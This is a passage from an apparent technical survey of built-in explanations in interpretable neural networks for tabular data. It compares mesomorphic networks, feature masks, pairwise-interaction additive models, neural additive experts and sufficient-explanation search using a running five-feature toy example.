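F(x) = w0(x) + w1(x)·x1 + … + wp(x)·xp

A deep network takes all the features and outputs a weight w_i(x) for each one. The user reads off w_i(x)·x_i as the contribution of feature i. Since every weight can depend on every feature, the model can represent interactions that an additive network can't.

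Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, recognized that this form guarantees little by itself. With unconstrained weights, the model is almost as powerful as any deep network and no easier to interpret. The example model shows why. Each of the following sets of weights, with w1 = 1, gives the correct logit for all 32 inputs:

- **One feature first:** w0 = −3, w2 = 3·x3, w3 = 0, w4 = 4, w5 = 4·(1 − x4)
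- **Equal split:** w0 = −3, w2 = 1.5·x3, w3 = 1.5·x2, w4 = 4 − 2·x5, w5 = 4 − 2·x4
- **Local slopes:** w0 = −3 − 3·x2·x3 + 4·x4·x5, w2 = 3·x3, w3 = 3·x2, w4 = 4·(1 − x5), w5 = 4·(1 − x4)

At all ones, they report very different contributions:

| Weights | Constant | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature first | −3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Equal split | −3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
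| Local slopes | −2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

All three rows show quantities that a network could use to compute its prediction. Training for accuracy does not favor any one of them.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a penalty to make the weights behave like the coefficients of a linear model near each input. For raw features, the training loss is

classification loss + λ·‖∇F(x) − w(x)‖

where ∇F(x) is the list of the logit's derivatives with respect to the features. By the product rule, the derivative with respect to feature j is w_j(x) plus the effect of feature j on the constant and on all the weights. The penalty pushes these extra effects to cancel out, so that w_j(x) alone tells the user how a small change in feature j affects the logit. A larger λ makes the weights more reliable as slopes but can reduce accuracy.

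If the network computes AND as x2·x3 and OR as x4 + x5 − x4·x5, only the last row of the table satisfies this condition exactly. Its contributions equal the one-at-a-time scores, so they also double count for x2 and x3 and are zero for x4 and x5. The effect of the OR term is now part of the constant, so the user can't trace it to any feature. Making the weights faithful to local changes therefore doesn't solve the problem of redundancy.

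Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, use the same form with a different constraint. ("Mesomorphic" is a term from chemistry for an intermediate state of matter, and here it means both deep and linear.) The network that produces the weights is a hypernetwork, meaning a network whose output is the parameters of another model. For p features and C classes, it outputs C·(p + 1) weights in one pass. The training loss is

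classification loss + λ·Σ |w_i(x)|

The second term pushes unneeded weights towards zero, which shortens the explanation. In *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) explain that, for a given class, a feature's weight is its local coefficient, and the weight times the feature's value is its total contribution to the logit. They also found that the original training method can collapse nearly everything into one weight or the constant.

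Kadra and colleagues justify the contribution w_i(x)·x_i as the change in output when feature i becomes zero, which is its average value because they standardize the features. But the calculation holds the weights fixed, whereas the network would compute new weights for the altered input. So although the contribution is a term in the sum, it doesn't predict what happens when the feature changes. In the equal-split version above, x4 contributes 2 points, but if x4 changes to 0, the weight of x5 rises from 2 to 4 and the logit stays at 5.

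Kadra and colleagues tested how far each local model extends on artificial two-feature data whose classes form two half-moons. The linear model produced for one point correctly classified 84% of that point's 10 nearest neighbors from each class and 77% of the nearest 200. On 35 real classification datasets, the full networks were not significantly less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. On the 18 datasets with two classes, they were significantly more accurate than neural additive models. On a census dataset, the full networks took 0.02 seconds to produce both predictions and contributions, while SHAP took 565 seconds to explain a comparable network.

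The contributions agreed less closely with Shapley values when the outcome was not linear in the features. On three artificial datasets, the correlation was 0.999 for a linear outcome, 0.875 for a piecewise constant one and 0.741 for another nonlinear one. KernelSHAP's correlation was 0.999 on all three. In this network, unlike in an additive one, a built-in contribution and a Shapley value can therefore be different quantities.

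### Masks and selectors

The third design uses two networks. A selector takes all the features and outputs a mask, with one number between 0 and 1 for each feature. A predictor then receives only the masked input:

m = selector(x)
F(x) = predictor(m·x)

The mask multiplies each feature separately, and Ji and colleagues classify masks as a kind of input-dependent coefficient. But the masked features go into another network instead of a sum, so the mask shows which features the predictor could use, not whether each one raised or lowered the logit or by how much.

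The ideal mask keeps the smallest set of features that leaves the predicted probability unchanged. When all features in the example model equal 1, this set contains x1, x2, x3 and either x4 or x5. A selector therefore shows that at least one of x4 and x5 matters, which one-at-a-time perturbation misses, but its choice between them is arbitrary. The size of the set also depends on the penalty for including features. Turning off x1 lowers the probability only from 0.993 to 0.982, so even a moderate penalty could remove x1 from the explanation.

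A selector that makes all-or-nothing choices is hard to train. A tiny change in its weights usually doesn't change which features it keeps, so there is no derivative for backpropagation to use. *INVASE*, by Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, addresses this with three networks: a selector, a predictor and a baseline network that helps train the selector. The selector outputs a probability of keeping each feature. Training draws random masks from these probabilities and adjusts the selector's weights to make successful masks more likely, as in reinforcement learning. Comparing each result with a baseline makes training less noisy, as SLDS LMU's *Learning to explain* shows for a simple constant baseline. Unlike the earlier method L2X, INVASE can select a different number of features for each input.

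Arık and Pfister (2019), in *TabNet*, avoid random draws by using a mask with continuous values. TabNet makes its prediction in several steps:

1. Compute a score for each feature from the results of the previous step.
2. Convert the scores into a mask whose entries sum to 1, with many of them exactly 0.
3. Multiply the features by the mask and pass them through a small network.
4. Add that network's output to the running total, and discourage later steps from using the same features again.

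Step 2 converts the scores into mask values with a function called sparsemax. Scores of 1, 0.6 and −0.5 become mask values of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, whereas the more common softmax function would give 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. To get one importance score per feature, Arık and Pfister average the masks, giving more weight to the steps with larger outputs. They note that a mask value would be the feature's importance if each step were linear, which it isn't. The final scores are therefore a reasonable summary, but they aren't terms in the prediction. TabNet is still in use. *Prostate-VarBench* (2025) applied it to 56 features of genetic variants in prostate cancer.

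Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, also use a continuous mask but replace part of each feature with noise:

z = m·x + (1 − m)·r

Here r contains random values from each feature's column. A mask value of 1 passes the feature through unchanged, and a value of 0 replaces it completely. Because this formula is smooth, ordinary backpropagation can train both networks together. The loss is the classification error plus a penalty on the average mask value. The penalty starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, so the networks first learn to predict and then to do so with fewer features. A feature counts as selected if its mask value exceeds 0.5.

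Random replacement also blocks one way a hidden feature can still influence the prediction. If hidden features are always set to 0, the selector can learn to hide a feature only when it is positive, and the predictor can learn that a 0 means the feature was positive. The prediction then depends on a feature that the mask marks as unused.

Ellinson and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 11 features and known formulas. In one task, the outcome depends on the product of two features. In another, the eleventh feature determines whether the outcome depends on features 1 and 2 or on features 3 to 6. The table shows the percentage of relevant features that each method found and the percentage of its selected features that were irrelevant.

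| Method | Product: found | Product: irrelevant | Switch: found | Switch: irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100 | 0 | 99 | 4 |
| INVASE | 100 | 0 | 90 | 4 |
| REAL-x | 100 | 9 | 98 | 15 |
| SHAP | 64 | 36 | 72 | 38 |
| LIME | 19 | 81 | 54 | 51 |

SHAP and LIME only rank features, so the researchers had to specify how many to select. They chose five for the switch task, although only three features matter in half of the cases, which inflates the percentage of selected features that are irrelevant. The product task doesn't have this problem. It resembles exclusive-or, because the direction of each feature's effect depends on the sign of the other. A selector can select both features because the predictor needs them, but the mask doesn't show that they interact.

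On the three tasks with a switch, INVASE flagged the switch in about 51% of cases, compared with a median of 100% for Hide&Seek. Training and explaining took 5 seconds with Hide&Seek, 76 seconds with REAL-x and 79 minutes with INVASE.

The advantage was less consistent with realistic features. Ellinson and colleagues took the records of 30,000 credit-card customers and generated artificial outcomes from known formulas. On the three formulas with a switch, Hide&Seek best balanced finding relevant features against avoiding irrelevant ones. But on a formula that sums the squares of four features, it found only 67% of the relevant features, and 26% of its selections were irrelevant. INVASE made no errors on that task. When predicting the customers' actual defaults, the two methods scored almost the same, 0.770 and 0.771 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

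### Networks that expose components instead of features

Some interpretable networks add up contributions from learned components, each of which may combine several input features:

F(x) = c + v1·h1(x) + … + vk·hk(x)

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola recommend components for images, where a single pixel means little. In their network for handwritten digits, one component seems to respond to diagonal strokes. Columns in a table already have meanings, so replacing them with components gives up a direct answer about each feature.

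In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) apply the idea to tabular data. They first train an ordinary network, then a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the outputs of the network's last hidden layer from a set of components, only some of which are active for any one input. They then retrain the final layer and merge it with the autoencoder's decoder, so each class's logit becomes a weighted sum of the active components, and each component's contribution to the sum is exact.

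The components have no names, so Elhadri and colleagues search for a rule that describes the training rows that strongly activate each one. In a census dataset for predicting income, the rule for one component is that the person is unmarried, is at most 22.5 years old and works at most 32.5 hours a week. This rule covers only 38% of the rows that strongly activate the component. Age also appears in the rules for many other components, so the network doesn't provide one overall contribution for age.

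A prediction uses about 3 active components on average in a spam dataset, 29 in the census data and 115 in a dataset on forest cover. Elhadri and colleagues compare models by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms and counts every class equally. In the census data, the network's macro F1 was 0.795, almost the same as an ordinary network's 0.796 and slightly above logistic regression's 0.782. For forest cover, it was 0.878, compared with 0.870 for the ordinary network and 0.476 for logistic regression. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc explanations, and that some components have no rule even though the network uses them to predict.

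## What happens when a built-in architecture includes interactions?

An additive network can't reproduce the example model, but adding subnetworks that take two features at a time removes that limit. The logit becomes

F(x) = β + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Each pair term f_jk is a small network with two inputs and one output, so its plot is a surface instead of a curve. The example model needs only two pair terms, f_23 and f_45. The first equals 3 when x2 and x3 are both on and 0 otherwise, and the second equals 4 when x4 or x5 is on and 0 otherwise. Adding them to β = −3 and f_1 = x1 gives the correct logit for all 32 inputs.

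In exchange, the network no longer computes a contribution for x4 alone. When every input is 1, f_45 adds 4 points for x4 and x5 together, and nothing in the network determines how many of them belong to x4. To get a number for x4, an analyst has to apply a rule afterwards. An equal split, for example, gives x4 2 points, but the network never uses that 2 to predict.

### Choosing and displaying the pairs

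A model with 20 features has 20 curves and 190 possible pair surfaces. To understand one feature, a reader might have to examine its curve and 19 surfaces, so designers usually include only some of the pairs.

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, call an additive model with selected pair terms a GA2M. They build the curves and surfaces from small decision trees, but neural versions have borrowed their method of ranking pairs, which is called FAST:

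1. Fit an additive model and compute its residuals, the part of each outcome that it fails to predict.
2. For each pair, cut both features' ranges in two, which makes four regions, and predict the average residual in each region.
3. Try every position of the cuts and keep the one with the smallest squared error.
4. Rank the pairs by that error, and fit pair terms for the best ones to the residuals.

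The least-squares additive fit to the example model leaves an average residual of 0.75 when x2 and x3 are equal and −0.75 when they differ. The average is −1 when x4 and x5 are equal and 1 when they differ. For the other eight pairs, the average is 0 in all four regions, so the ranking correctly puts these two pairs first.

On artificial data with 10 features and 10,000 rows, FAST placed 10 of the 11 interacting pairs at the top of its ranking in about ten seconds, while one of the most accurate alternatives took almost a week. Correlated features can mislead FAST. If x1 interacts with x2, and x6 is nearly a copy of x1, then x2 and x6 also seem to interact. Lou and colleagues found that the false pair's weight shrank quickly when they fitted it together with the true one.

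In *GAMI-Net*, Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020) use neural networks for both the curves and the surfaces. They train all the curves first and delete the unimportant ones. They then rank the pairs of features with FAST, train surfaces for at most 20 pairs by default, delete the unimportant surfaces, and retrain what remains. Each surface appears as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and color showing the points added or subtracted. On records of 45,211 bank clients, the final network had 11 curves and 8 surfaces for 16 features, few enough for a person to look at them all.

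GAMI-Net considers a pair of features only if at least one of them kept its individual curve. This restriction saves time, and removing it made no significant difference to accuracy in the researchers' simulation. But the restriction can exclude a pure exclusive-or. If all four combinations of the two features' values are equally common, neither feature predicts anything alone, so both curves are flat, GAMI-Net deletes them, and it never considers the pair.

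How much accuracy pair terms add depends on the data. In a letter-recognition task, Lou and colleagues reduced the error rate from 17.8% to 8.6% by adding them, while a random forest had an error rate of 6.2%. In a physics task, the error rate fell only from 28.8% to 28.2%, slightly better than the random forest's 28.5%. Across five classification datasets, models with pair terms made 19% fewer errors on average than additive models without them, and random forests made 21% fewer. However, some of the models had 1,000 pair terms, so the results don't show how accurate a model can be if it must be small enough for a person to read in full.

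### Moving points between curves and surfaces

Pair terms also make the curves ambiguous. Here are four ways to write the OR term of the example model, and all of them give 0 points when both features are off and 4 otherwise:

| Version | Constant | Curve of x4 | Curve of x5 | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 if either is on |
| Large curves | 0 | 4 if on | 4 if on | −4 if both are on |
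| Smaller curves | 0 | 2 if on | 2 if on | 2 if exactly one is on |
| Centred | 3 | 1 if on, −1 if off | 1 if on, −1 if off | 1 if they differ, −1 if equal |

Someone who looked only at x4's curve would conclude from the first version that x4 does nothing by itself, and from the second that it adds 4 points. Both versions make identical predictions, so training for accuracy doesn't favor either one.

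*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rule that gives the last version. The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) assigns to a pair only what the single features cannot explain. In a table of pair values, every row and every column must therefore average zero, weighted by how common each combination is. The algorithm subtracts each row's average from the pair term and adds it to the corresponding feature's curve, does the same for the columns, and repeats until all the averages are zero. It then moves the average of each curve into the constant. None of these steps changes a prediction. If all combinations are equally common, one pass is enough.

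After this procedure, the AND term of the example model has a pair term of 0.75 when x2 and x3 are equal and −0.75 when they differ. The pattern for OR differs only in size and sign. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that AND and OR are both exclusive-or plus main effects (the effects of single features). The pair values also match the average residuals that FAST computes, because in both cases the single-feature curves already account for everything they can.

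Under this rule, the curves depend on the data as well as the network. If x4 and x5 are independent and each is on for half the people, switching x4 on raises its curve by 2 points. If each is on for 90%, the rise is only 0.4 points, because x4 matters only for the 10% who lack x5. A bank that applied the rule to a new group of customers could therefore get a different curve even though the network and its predictions for each input had not changed.

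The ambiguity affects real models too. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees with pair terms on California house prices, and the original map of the interaction between latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Moving the averages into the curves removed the error. In a GA2M that predicted deaths in intensive care, the same correction hardly changed the curve for age, but it changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, a lot. So a GA2M reduces the ambiguity by fitting the curves before the surfaces, but doesn't eliminate it.

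GAMI-Net approximates the same rule during training by penalizing the average product of a pair term and each of its features' curves. A larger penalty separates the pair term from the curves more cleanly, but can reduce accuracy if it is too large. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, impose the zero averages when they fit curves and surfaces to the outputs of any trained model. They note that the result still isn't always unique. If two columns are identical, for example, effects can move from one curve to the other without changing any prediction on the data. To break the tie, they choose the version with the smallest average squared effects, which in this example splits the effect equally between the two columns.

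### One person's contributions, and the link to Shapley values

Fixing the curves and surfaces still doesn't give x4 a single contribution. In the centred version at all ones, the curve of x4 adds 1 point and the pair term subtracts 1. There are three reasonable ways to combine them:

- The curve alone gives x4 a contribution of 1.
- The curve plus the whole pair term gives 0.
- The curve plus half the pair term gives 0.5.

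If all 32 inputs are equally likely, each result matches one from a perturbation method that draws replacement values at random. Revealing x4 when every other feature is hidden raises the average logit by 1, while hiding only x4 changes nothing because x5 is still on. The Shapley value is the average of these two effects, 0.5. A network with pair terms therefore shows the two quantities that these methods combine differently, but it doesn't settle the disagreement between the methods.

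*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) proves a general version of this link. It defines n-Shapley values, which assign a number to every group of up to n features. These are ordinary Shapley values when n = 1 and include pairs when n = 2. If a model is additive apart from interactions among at most n features, its n-Shapley values recover its terms exactly. The Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap indices give the same numbers when they cover groups of the same size. The theorem requires either that the replacement values don't depend on the known features or that the features are independent.

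The recovered terms depend on the choice of replacement values, and the network may have stored its curves and surfaces in another form. For the example model with every input set to 1, an all-zeros baseline gives 4 for x4, 4 for x5 and −4 for their pair, while random draws from equally common inputs give 1, 1 and −1. Both sets are correct for the same network.

For a network limited to pairs, then, an analyst could get the same surfaces by perturbing its inputs. The advantage of the built-in design is that it rules out interactions among more than two features. An unrestricted network may contain interactions among many features, which are hard to measure. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover interactions from a checkerboard pattern, using up to a million samples to estimate each average. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely, but they could detect a seven-way one without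 measuring it precisely. With too few samples, the estimates showed nonexistent interactions among fewer features.

### Several experts for each feature

Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, include interactions but still produce one number per feature. Each feature has several small networks, called experts, and each expert has its own curve for that feature. A gate looks at all the features and decides how much weight each expert gets:

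contribution of feature i = Σ r_ik(x)·g_ik(x_i)

Here g_ik is the curve of expert k, and its weight r_ik depends on the whole input. The weights are never negative and sum to 1 for each feature. The logit is a constant plus all the contributions.

In one simulation, the first feature's effect followed a wavy curve that flipped upside down when the second feature changed sign. A plain additive network averaged the two curves into a nearly straight line, while the network with experts recovered both.

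The training loss includes λ times the average squared difference between each expert's output and the mean of the experts for that feature. As λ grows, the experts become identical, the gate stops mattering, and the network becomes additive. Xiong and colleagues measure additivity as the share of the variation in a feature's contribution that the feature's own value explains, averaged over the features. On California house prices, this share and the prediction error varied with λ as follows:

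| λ | Additivity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 barely reduces accuracy, but making the network fully additive raises the error by 29%. A developer can use such a table to decide how much accuracy to give up for simpler curves.

With λ = 0.1, the network was more accurate than a plain additive one on all six datasets tested, five of which are shown in the table. Lower scores are better for housing, and higher scores are better for the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

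| Model | Housing | Intensive care (MIMIC-II) | Intensive care (MIMIC-III) | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive network | 0.572 | 0.834 | 0.813 | 0.910 | 0.977 |
| Additive network with pairs | 0.492 | 0.843 | 0.825 | 0.912 | 0.985 |
| Neural additive experts | 0.451 | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.927 | 0.982 |
| Unrestricted network | 0.501 | 0.835 | 0.815 | 0.914 | 0.981 |
| Boosted trees | 0.443 | 0.844 | 0.819 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

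The gains over the additive network are large for housing and clear for income. For MIMIC-II and credit, they are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

Each feature's plot shows a band from the lowest expert to the highest, and the feature's contribution always lies inside it, even for inputs unlike the training data. Xiong and colleagues count one plot per feature as a full explanation, so 20 features need 20 plots instead of up to 210. This count leaves out the gate. For instance, the band for house prices is wide between longitudes −120 and −119, and most houses lie near its lower edge. To learn why a particular house is near the top, a reader also needs its latitude, which the researchers show on a separate interaction plot.

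The predictions also don't fully determine the single number per feature. For the OR term with both features on, the experts and gates could assign 4 points to x4 and none to x5, or 2 points to each, without changing any prediction. The penalty favors the even split, which requires a 2-point gap between two of x4's experts and another between two of x5's. The uneven split requires a 4-point gap for x5, and because the gaps are squared, one gap of 4 adds more to the penalty than two gaps of 2. But this preference is a side effect of a penalty meant to control additivity, and it is weak when λ is small.

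### Which features are enough to guarantee the class?

Some questions can be answered without dividing the pair terms. A sufficient explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the class, however the other features vary within a stated range. An applicant might learn that income and debt alone fix the decision as long as no other feature changes by more than 10%. The set contains no signed amounts, and smaller sets are easier to understand.

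Checking whether a set of features is sufficient takes a verification query, in which a program called a verifier tries to prove that no allowed input changes the class. The usual search is greedy. It starts with all the features and drops each one in turn if the class is still guaranteed without it. The result contains no unnecessary features, but it may not be the smallest possible set. In the example model, suppose the input is all ones, features outside the set can take either value, and a logit of 0 counts as a yes. Dropping x4, x5 and x1 first leaves x2 and x3, neither of which can be dropped, even though x4 alone is sufficient.

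In an additive network, Bassan and colleagues find a smallest set by sorting the features by how much harm each could do. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that this takes at most a linear number of queries. The sorting method fails when features interact, because letting x4 and x5 both vary can take away 4 points, although letting either one vary alone takes away none.

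Refaeli and colleagues study additive networks whose terms can include any number of features. They prove that for some fixed limit on term size, finding a smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, as it is for unrestricted networks. Σ₂ᴾ contains questions of the form "is there a set of features such that the predicted class stays the same however the other features vary?" Under standard assumptions, the search needs exponentially many verification queries in the worst case. The theorem doesn't establish that terms with two features are enough to make the problem this hard.

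They also give two conditions under which the number of queries is linear again. One is to require a stronger guarantee, which lets a feature that appears in several terms take a different value in each. The worst losses of the terms then add up, and an optimization program can search for the smallest set. The guarantee is safe but sometimes too cautious. Suppose x2 appears in two terms, which are worth −2 and 3 when x2 is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The sum is 1 either way, so x2 doesn't need to be fixed. But the stronger guarantee must also cover −2 and −2, which no real input produces, so the set without x2 fails.

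The other condition is that the interactions form small separate clusters. The algorithm puts features that share a term into one cluster and treats each cluster as a single term. No feature then appears twice, so the stronger guarantee is the same as the ordinary one, and the result is a true smallest set. The example model has the clusters x1, x2 with x3, and x4 with x5. These are the largest losses at all ones:

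| Features that may vary | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| x1 | 1 |
| x2, x3 or both | 3 |
| x4 or x5, but not both | 0 |
| x4 and x5 | 4 |

The logit is 5, so the prediction holds only if the losses total at most 5. Letting x1 to x4 vary lowers the logit by at most 4, and letting all five features vary lowers it by up to 8. A smallest sufficient set therefore contains one feature, either x4 or x5. The choice between them is arbitrary, so a feature's absence from the set doesn't show that it is unimportant.

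This method needs sparse interactions, because a chain of overlapping pairs merges all the features into one cluster, as it does in Archipelago.

Refaeli and colleagues tested both methods on nine tabular datasets, allowing inputs within a radius of 0.1 of the actual one. They compared the methods with two greedy searches that dropped features in different orders. For the networks with small clusters, the next table gives the average explanation size as a percentage of the features and the average time in seconds. The greedy columns show the better of the two searches on each measure.

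| Dataset | Size: new method | Size: greedy | Time: new method | Time: greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 19.5 | 23.7 | 867 | 1,070 |
| Bike sharing | 23.5 | 29.1 | 243 | 582 |
| Breast cancer | 1.6 | 1.7 | 46 | 166 |
| California housing | 15.7 | 15.8 | 50 | 10 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 19.7 | 23.7 | 40 | 168 |
| Diabetes | 8.8 | 9.7 | 69 | 59 |
| German credit | 31.3 | 54.8 | 216 | 1,620 |
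| Heart disease | 18.9 | 24.5 | 183 | 921 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 21.1 | 55.2 | 710 | 2,991 |

The new method found smaller sets on all nine datasets and was faster on seven. The difference in size was negligible for breast cancer and California housing, and largest for the two credit datasets, where the greedy sets contained more than half the features.

For the stronger guarantee, the researchers used networks with a term for every pair of features. The new method was faster on eight datasets, taking 63 seconds instead of about 2,200 on the income data, but it found the smallest sets on only four. On the home-equity data, both greedy searches averaged almost exactly an hour. Many runs may therefore have hit a time limit and returned sets that could have been smaller.

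Restricting the networks to small clusters lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points compared with the networks that had every pair, and raised it on some datasets, including home-equity credit (from 72.5% to 74.1%). On the bike-sharing data, allowing terms with up to four features raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but the clusters also grew, and the method no longer finished for every input.

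Verifiers can't yet handle the largest neural networks. Refaeli and colleagues suggest training an unrestricted network, detecting its main interactions, and fitting a sparse additive network that includes them. The guarantee applies to the sparse network, so a lender that wants to give applicants this guarantee has to use the sparse network to make its decisions.

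## When are built-in contributions misleading?

Built-in contributions can be misleading when a network computes new weights for every input. Changing one feature can then change all the terms, so a feature's own term may not show how the output responds to that feature. In an additive network, the term does show this, because changing a feature changes only that feature's term. Built-in contributions are usually defended as faithful by construction, which means only that the displayed terms are the ones the network added up.

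### When one weight absorbs everything

The mesomorphic network of Kadra and colleagues produces a new linear model for each input, so it can make correct predictions with misleading weights. Hammer and colleagues illustrate this with the linear target y = x1 + 3·x2. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 4, y is 14. Weights of 1 and 3 give this value, with contributions of 2 and 12, but so do weights of 7 and 0, with contributions of 14 and 0. Whenever x1 isn't zero, the network can predict y perfectly by setting the first weight to (x1 + 3·x2)/x1 and the second to 0. The contribution of x2 is then 0, even though y depends on it.

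The weights fail as soon as someone uses them to work out the effect of a change:

| Change | Output expected from weights 7 and 0 | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| x1 rises from 2 to 3 | 21 | 15 |
| x2 rises from 4 to 5 | 14 | 17 |

When x1 rises to 3, the network changes the weight from 7 to 5, and 5 × 3 is 15. One-at-a-time perturbation would give the right answer for both changes because it reruns the whole network.

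The original training method penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, including the constant, to keep explanations short. Hammer and colleagues argue that this encourages the collapse. For a given output, the penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the input with the largest absolute value, counting the constant as an input of 1. At (2, 4), a single weight of 3.5 on x2 gives a sum of 3.5, while the true weights give 4. The penalty therefore favors a wrong explanation here, although not the one with weights of 7 and 0, which gives 7. If both features lie between −1 and 1, as standardized features often do, the penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the constant.

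Hammer and colleagues observed this in an experiment with 2,000 training rows and the target 1 + x1 + x2 + x1·x2 plus a little noise. They inspected the weights at one test point, where x1 was −0.10 and x2 was −0.33. The true local effect of x1 there is 1 + x2, and the true local effect of x2 is 1 + x1.

| | Truth | Original network | Network with their remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
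| Effect of x1 | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Effect of x2 | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Mean squared error on the test set | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

The original network was almost as accurate as the noise allows, yet judging by its weights, neither feature appears to matter. This is only one test point, and the collapse depended on the kind of network that produced the weights. With TabResNet, a deeper design, the original method gave effects of 0.488 and 0.702, which are too small but not absurd, though its predictions were worse, with an error of 0.0444.

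The remedy, local fidelity regularization, adds a test to the training:

1. Take a training row and the weights that the network gives it.
2. Choose a neighboring row with the same class or a similar target value, and create an artificial row at a random point between the two.
3. Use the first row's weights to predict the output for the artificial row.
4. Run the network on the artificial row and compare the two outputs.
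5. Repeat with other artificial rows, and add the average squared difference to the training loss.

In the linear example, suppose the artificial row is (3, 4), for which the network outputs 15. The weights 7 and 0 predict 21, so the squared difference is 36, and the weights 1 and 3 predict 15, so it is zero.

The remedy uses perturbation to constrain a built-in explanation, since the weights have to predict how the network's output changes at nearby inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had the same aim when they penalized the gap between the weights and the network's derivatives. Hammer and colleagues prefer actual steps between neighboring rows because derivatives can pick up small, noisy fluctuations and penalizing them requires differentiating twice. But their test covers only the directions in which neighboring rows differ. If x1 and x2 always rise and fall together by the same amount,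 weights of 4 and 0 with a suitable constant pass as easily as weights of 1 and 3.

Hammer and colleagues also used XAI-Bench, a collection of artificial datasets for testing explanations. Their main measure, scaled infidelity, compares the model's response to small input changes with the response the explanation predicts. It is the average squared difference divided by the variance of the changes, and lower scores are better.

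| Data | Random scores | LIME | SHAP | Original network | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.98 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Nonlinear | 6.00 | 0.43 | 1.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Piecewise constant | 8.81 | 3.20 | 4.38 | 3.95 | 0.13 |

In the last row, the remedy scores far better than post-hoc methods, but the comparison is less direct than it seems. These are regression tasks, and LIME and SHAP explained an ordinary TabResNet instead of the mesomorphic network. The remedy may owe part of its lead to making the network smoother and so easier to explain. It also trains the network on nearly the same quantity that the measure scores, whereas SHAP divides a prediction's difference from a baseline among the features and isn't meant to predict small changes.

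The 0.13 also applies only when TabResNet generates the weights. With three other designs, the remedy reduced infidelity on the piecewise data from 4.47 to 3.45, from 19.11 to 3.61 and from 3.12 to 2.34, which still left the weights about as inaccurate as LIME's.

Measures based only on the ranking of the features differed little between the methods. The main exception was the correlation with Shapley values on the piecewise data, which was 0.34 for the original network, 0.81 with the remedy and 0.82 for LIME. The remedy is therefore much less useful to an analyst who only wants to rank the features than to one who wants to know the size of their effects.

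On seven real classification datasets, the remedy reduced infidelity to nearly zero and raised the average AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) from 0.808 to 0.818. Accuracy improved on five of the seven. On a dataset with 1,636 features, the tuning procedure chose too strong a penalty and AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.752.

Even weights that pass the test may not divide a prediction fairly among the features, because weights that match the local slopes are zero for redundant features such as x4 and x5. Hammer and colleagues acknowledge that their weights don't disentangle interactions, and suggest distributing the interactions among features using rules from cooperative game theory, the source of Shapley values.

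### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are another built-in quantity that people often read as an explanation, assuming that the network relied most on the feature with the largest weight. A network with attention computes a vector for each feature, or for each word of a text, and uses these weights to average the vectors. Ji and colleagues group attention with other designs that compute a coefficient for each feature, and note that attention's coefficients are never negative and sum to 1.

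Jain and Wallace challenged this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), using recurrent networks that process text. They found that attention weights generally correlated only weakly with derivatives and with the effects of removing one word at a time. They also searched for alternative weights and, for many inputs, found very different ones that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if two incompatible sets of weights lead to the same output, it is hard to present either as the reason for it.

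In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each input, so no trained network had produced them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention, it was harder to move the weights far from the originals, though how hard depended on the dataset. They also found that equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones on some datasets. Attention can't explain much on those datasets, so they are a poor test of whether it explains anything elsewhere. Finally, they argued that a second possible explanation refutes the first only if an explanation has to be unique.

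Both sides are partly right about the OR term in the example model. Suppose a network computes it as a weighted average of a value for x4 and a value for x5, and both values are 4 when both features are on. Attention weights of 1 and 0 then give 4 points, and so do weights of 0.5 and 0.5. As Jain and Wallace would expect, the weights can't be used to predict what would happen without x4. But a trained network does use one particular pair of weights, and that pair is part of how it computes its output.

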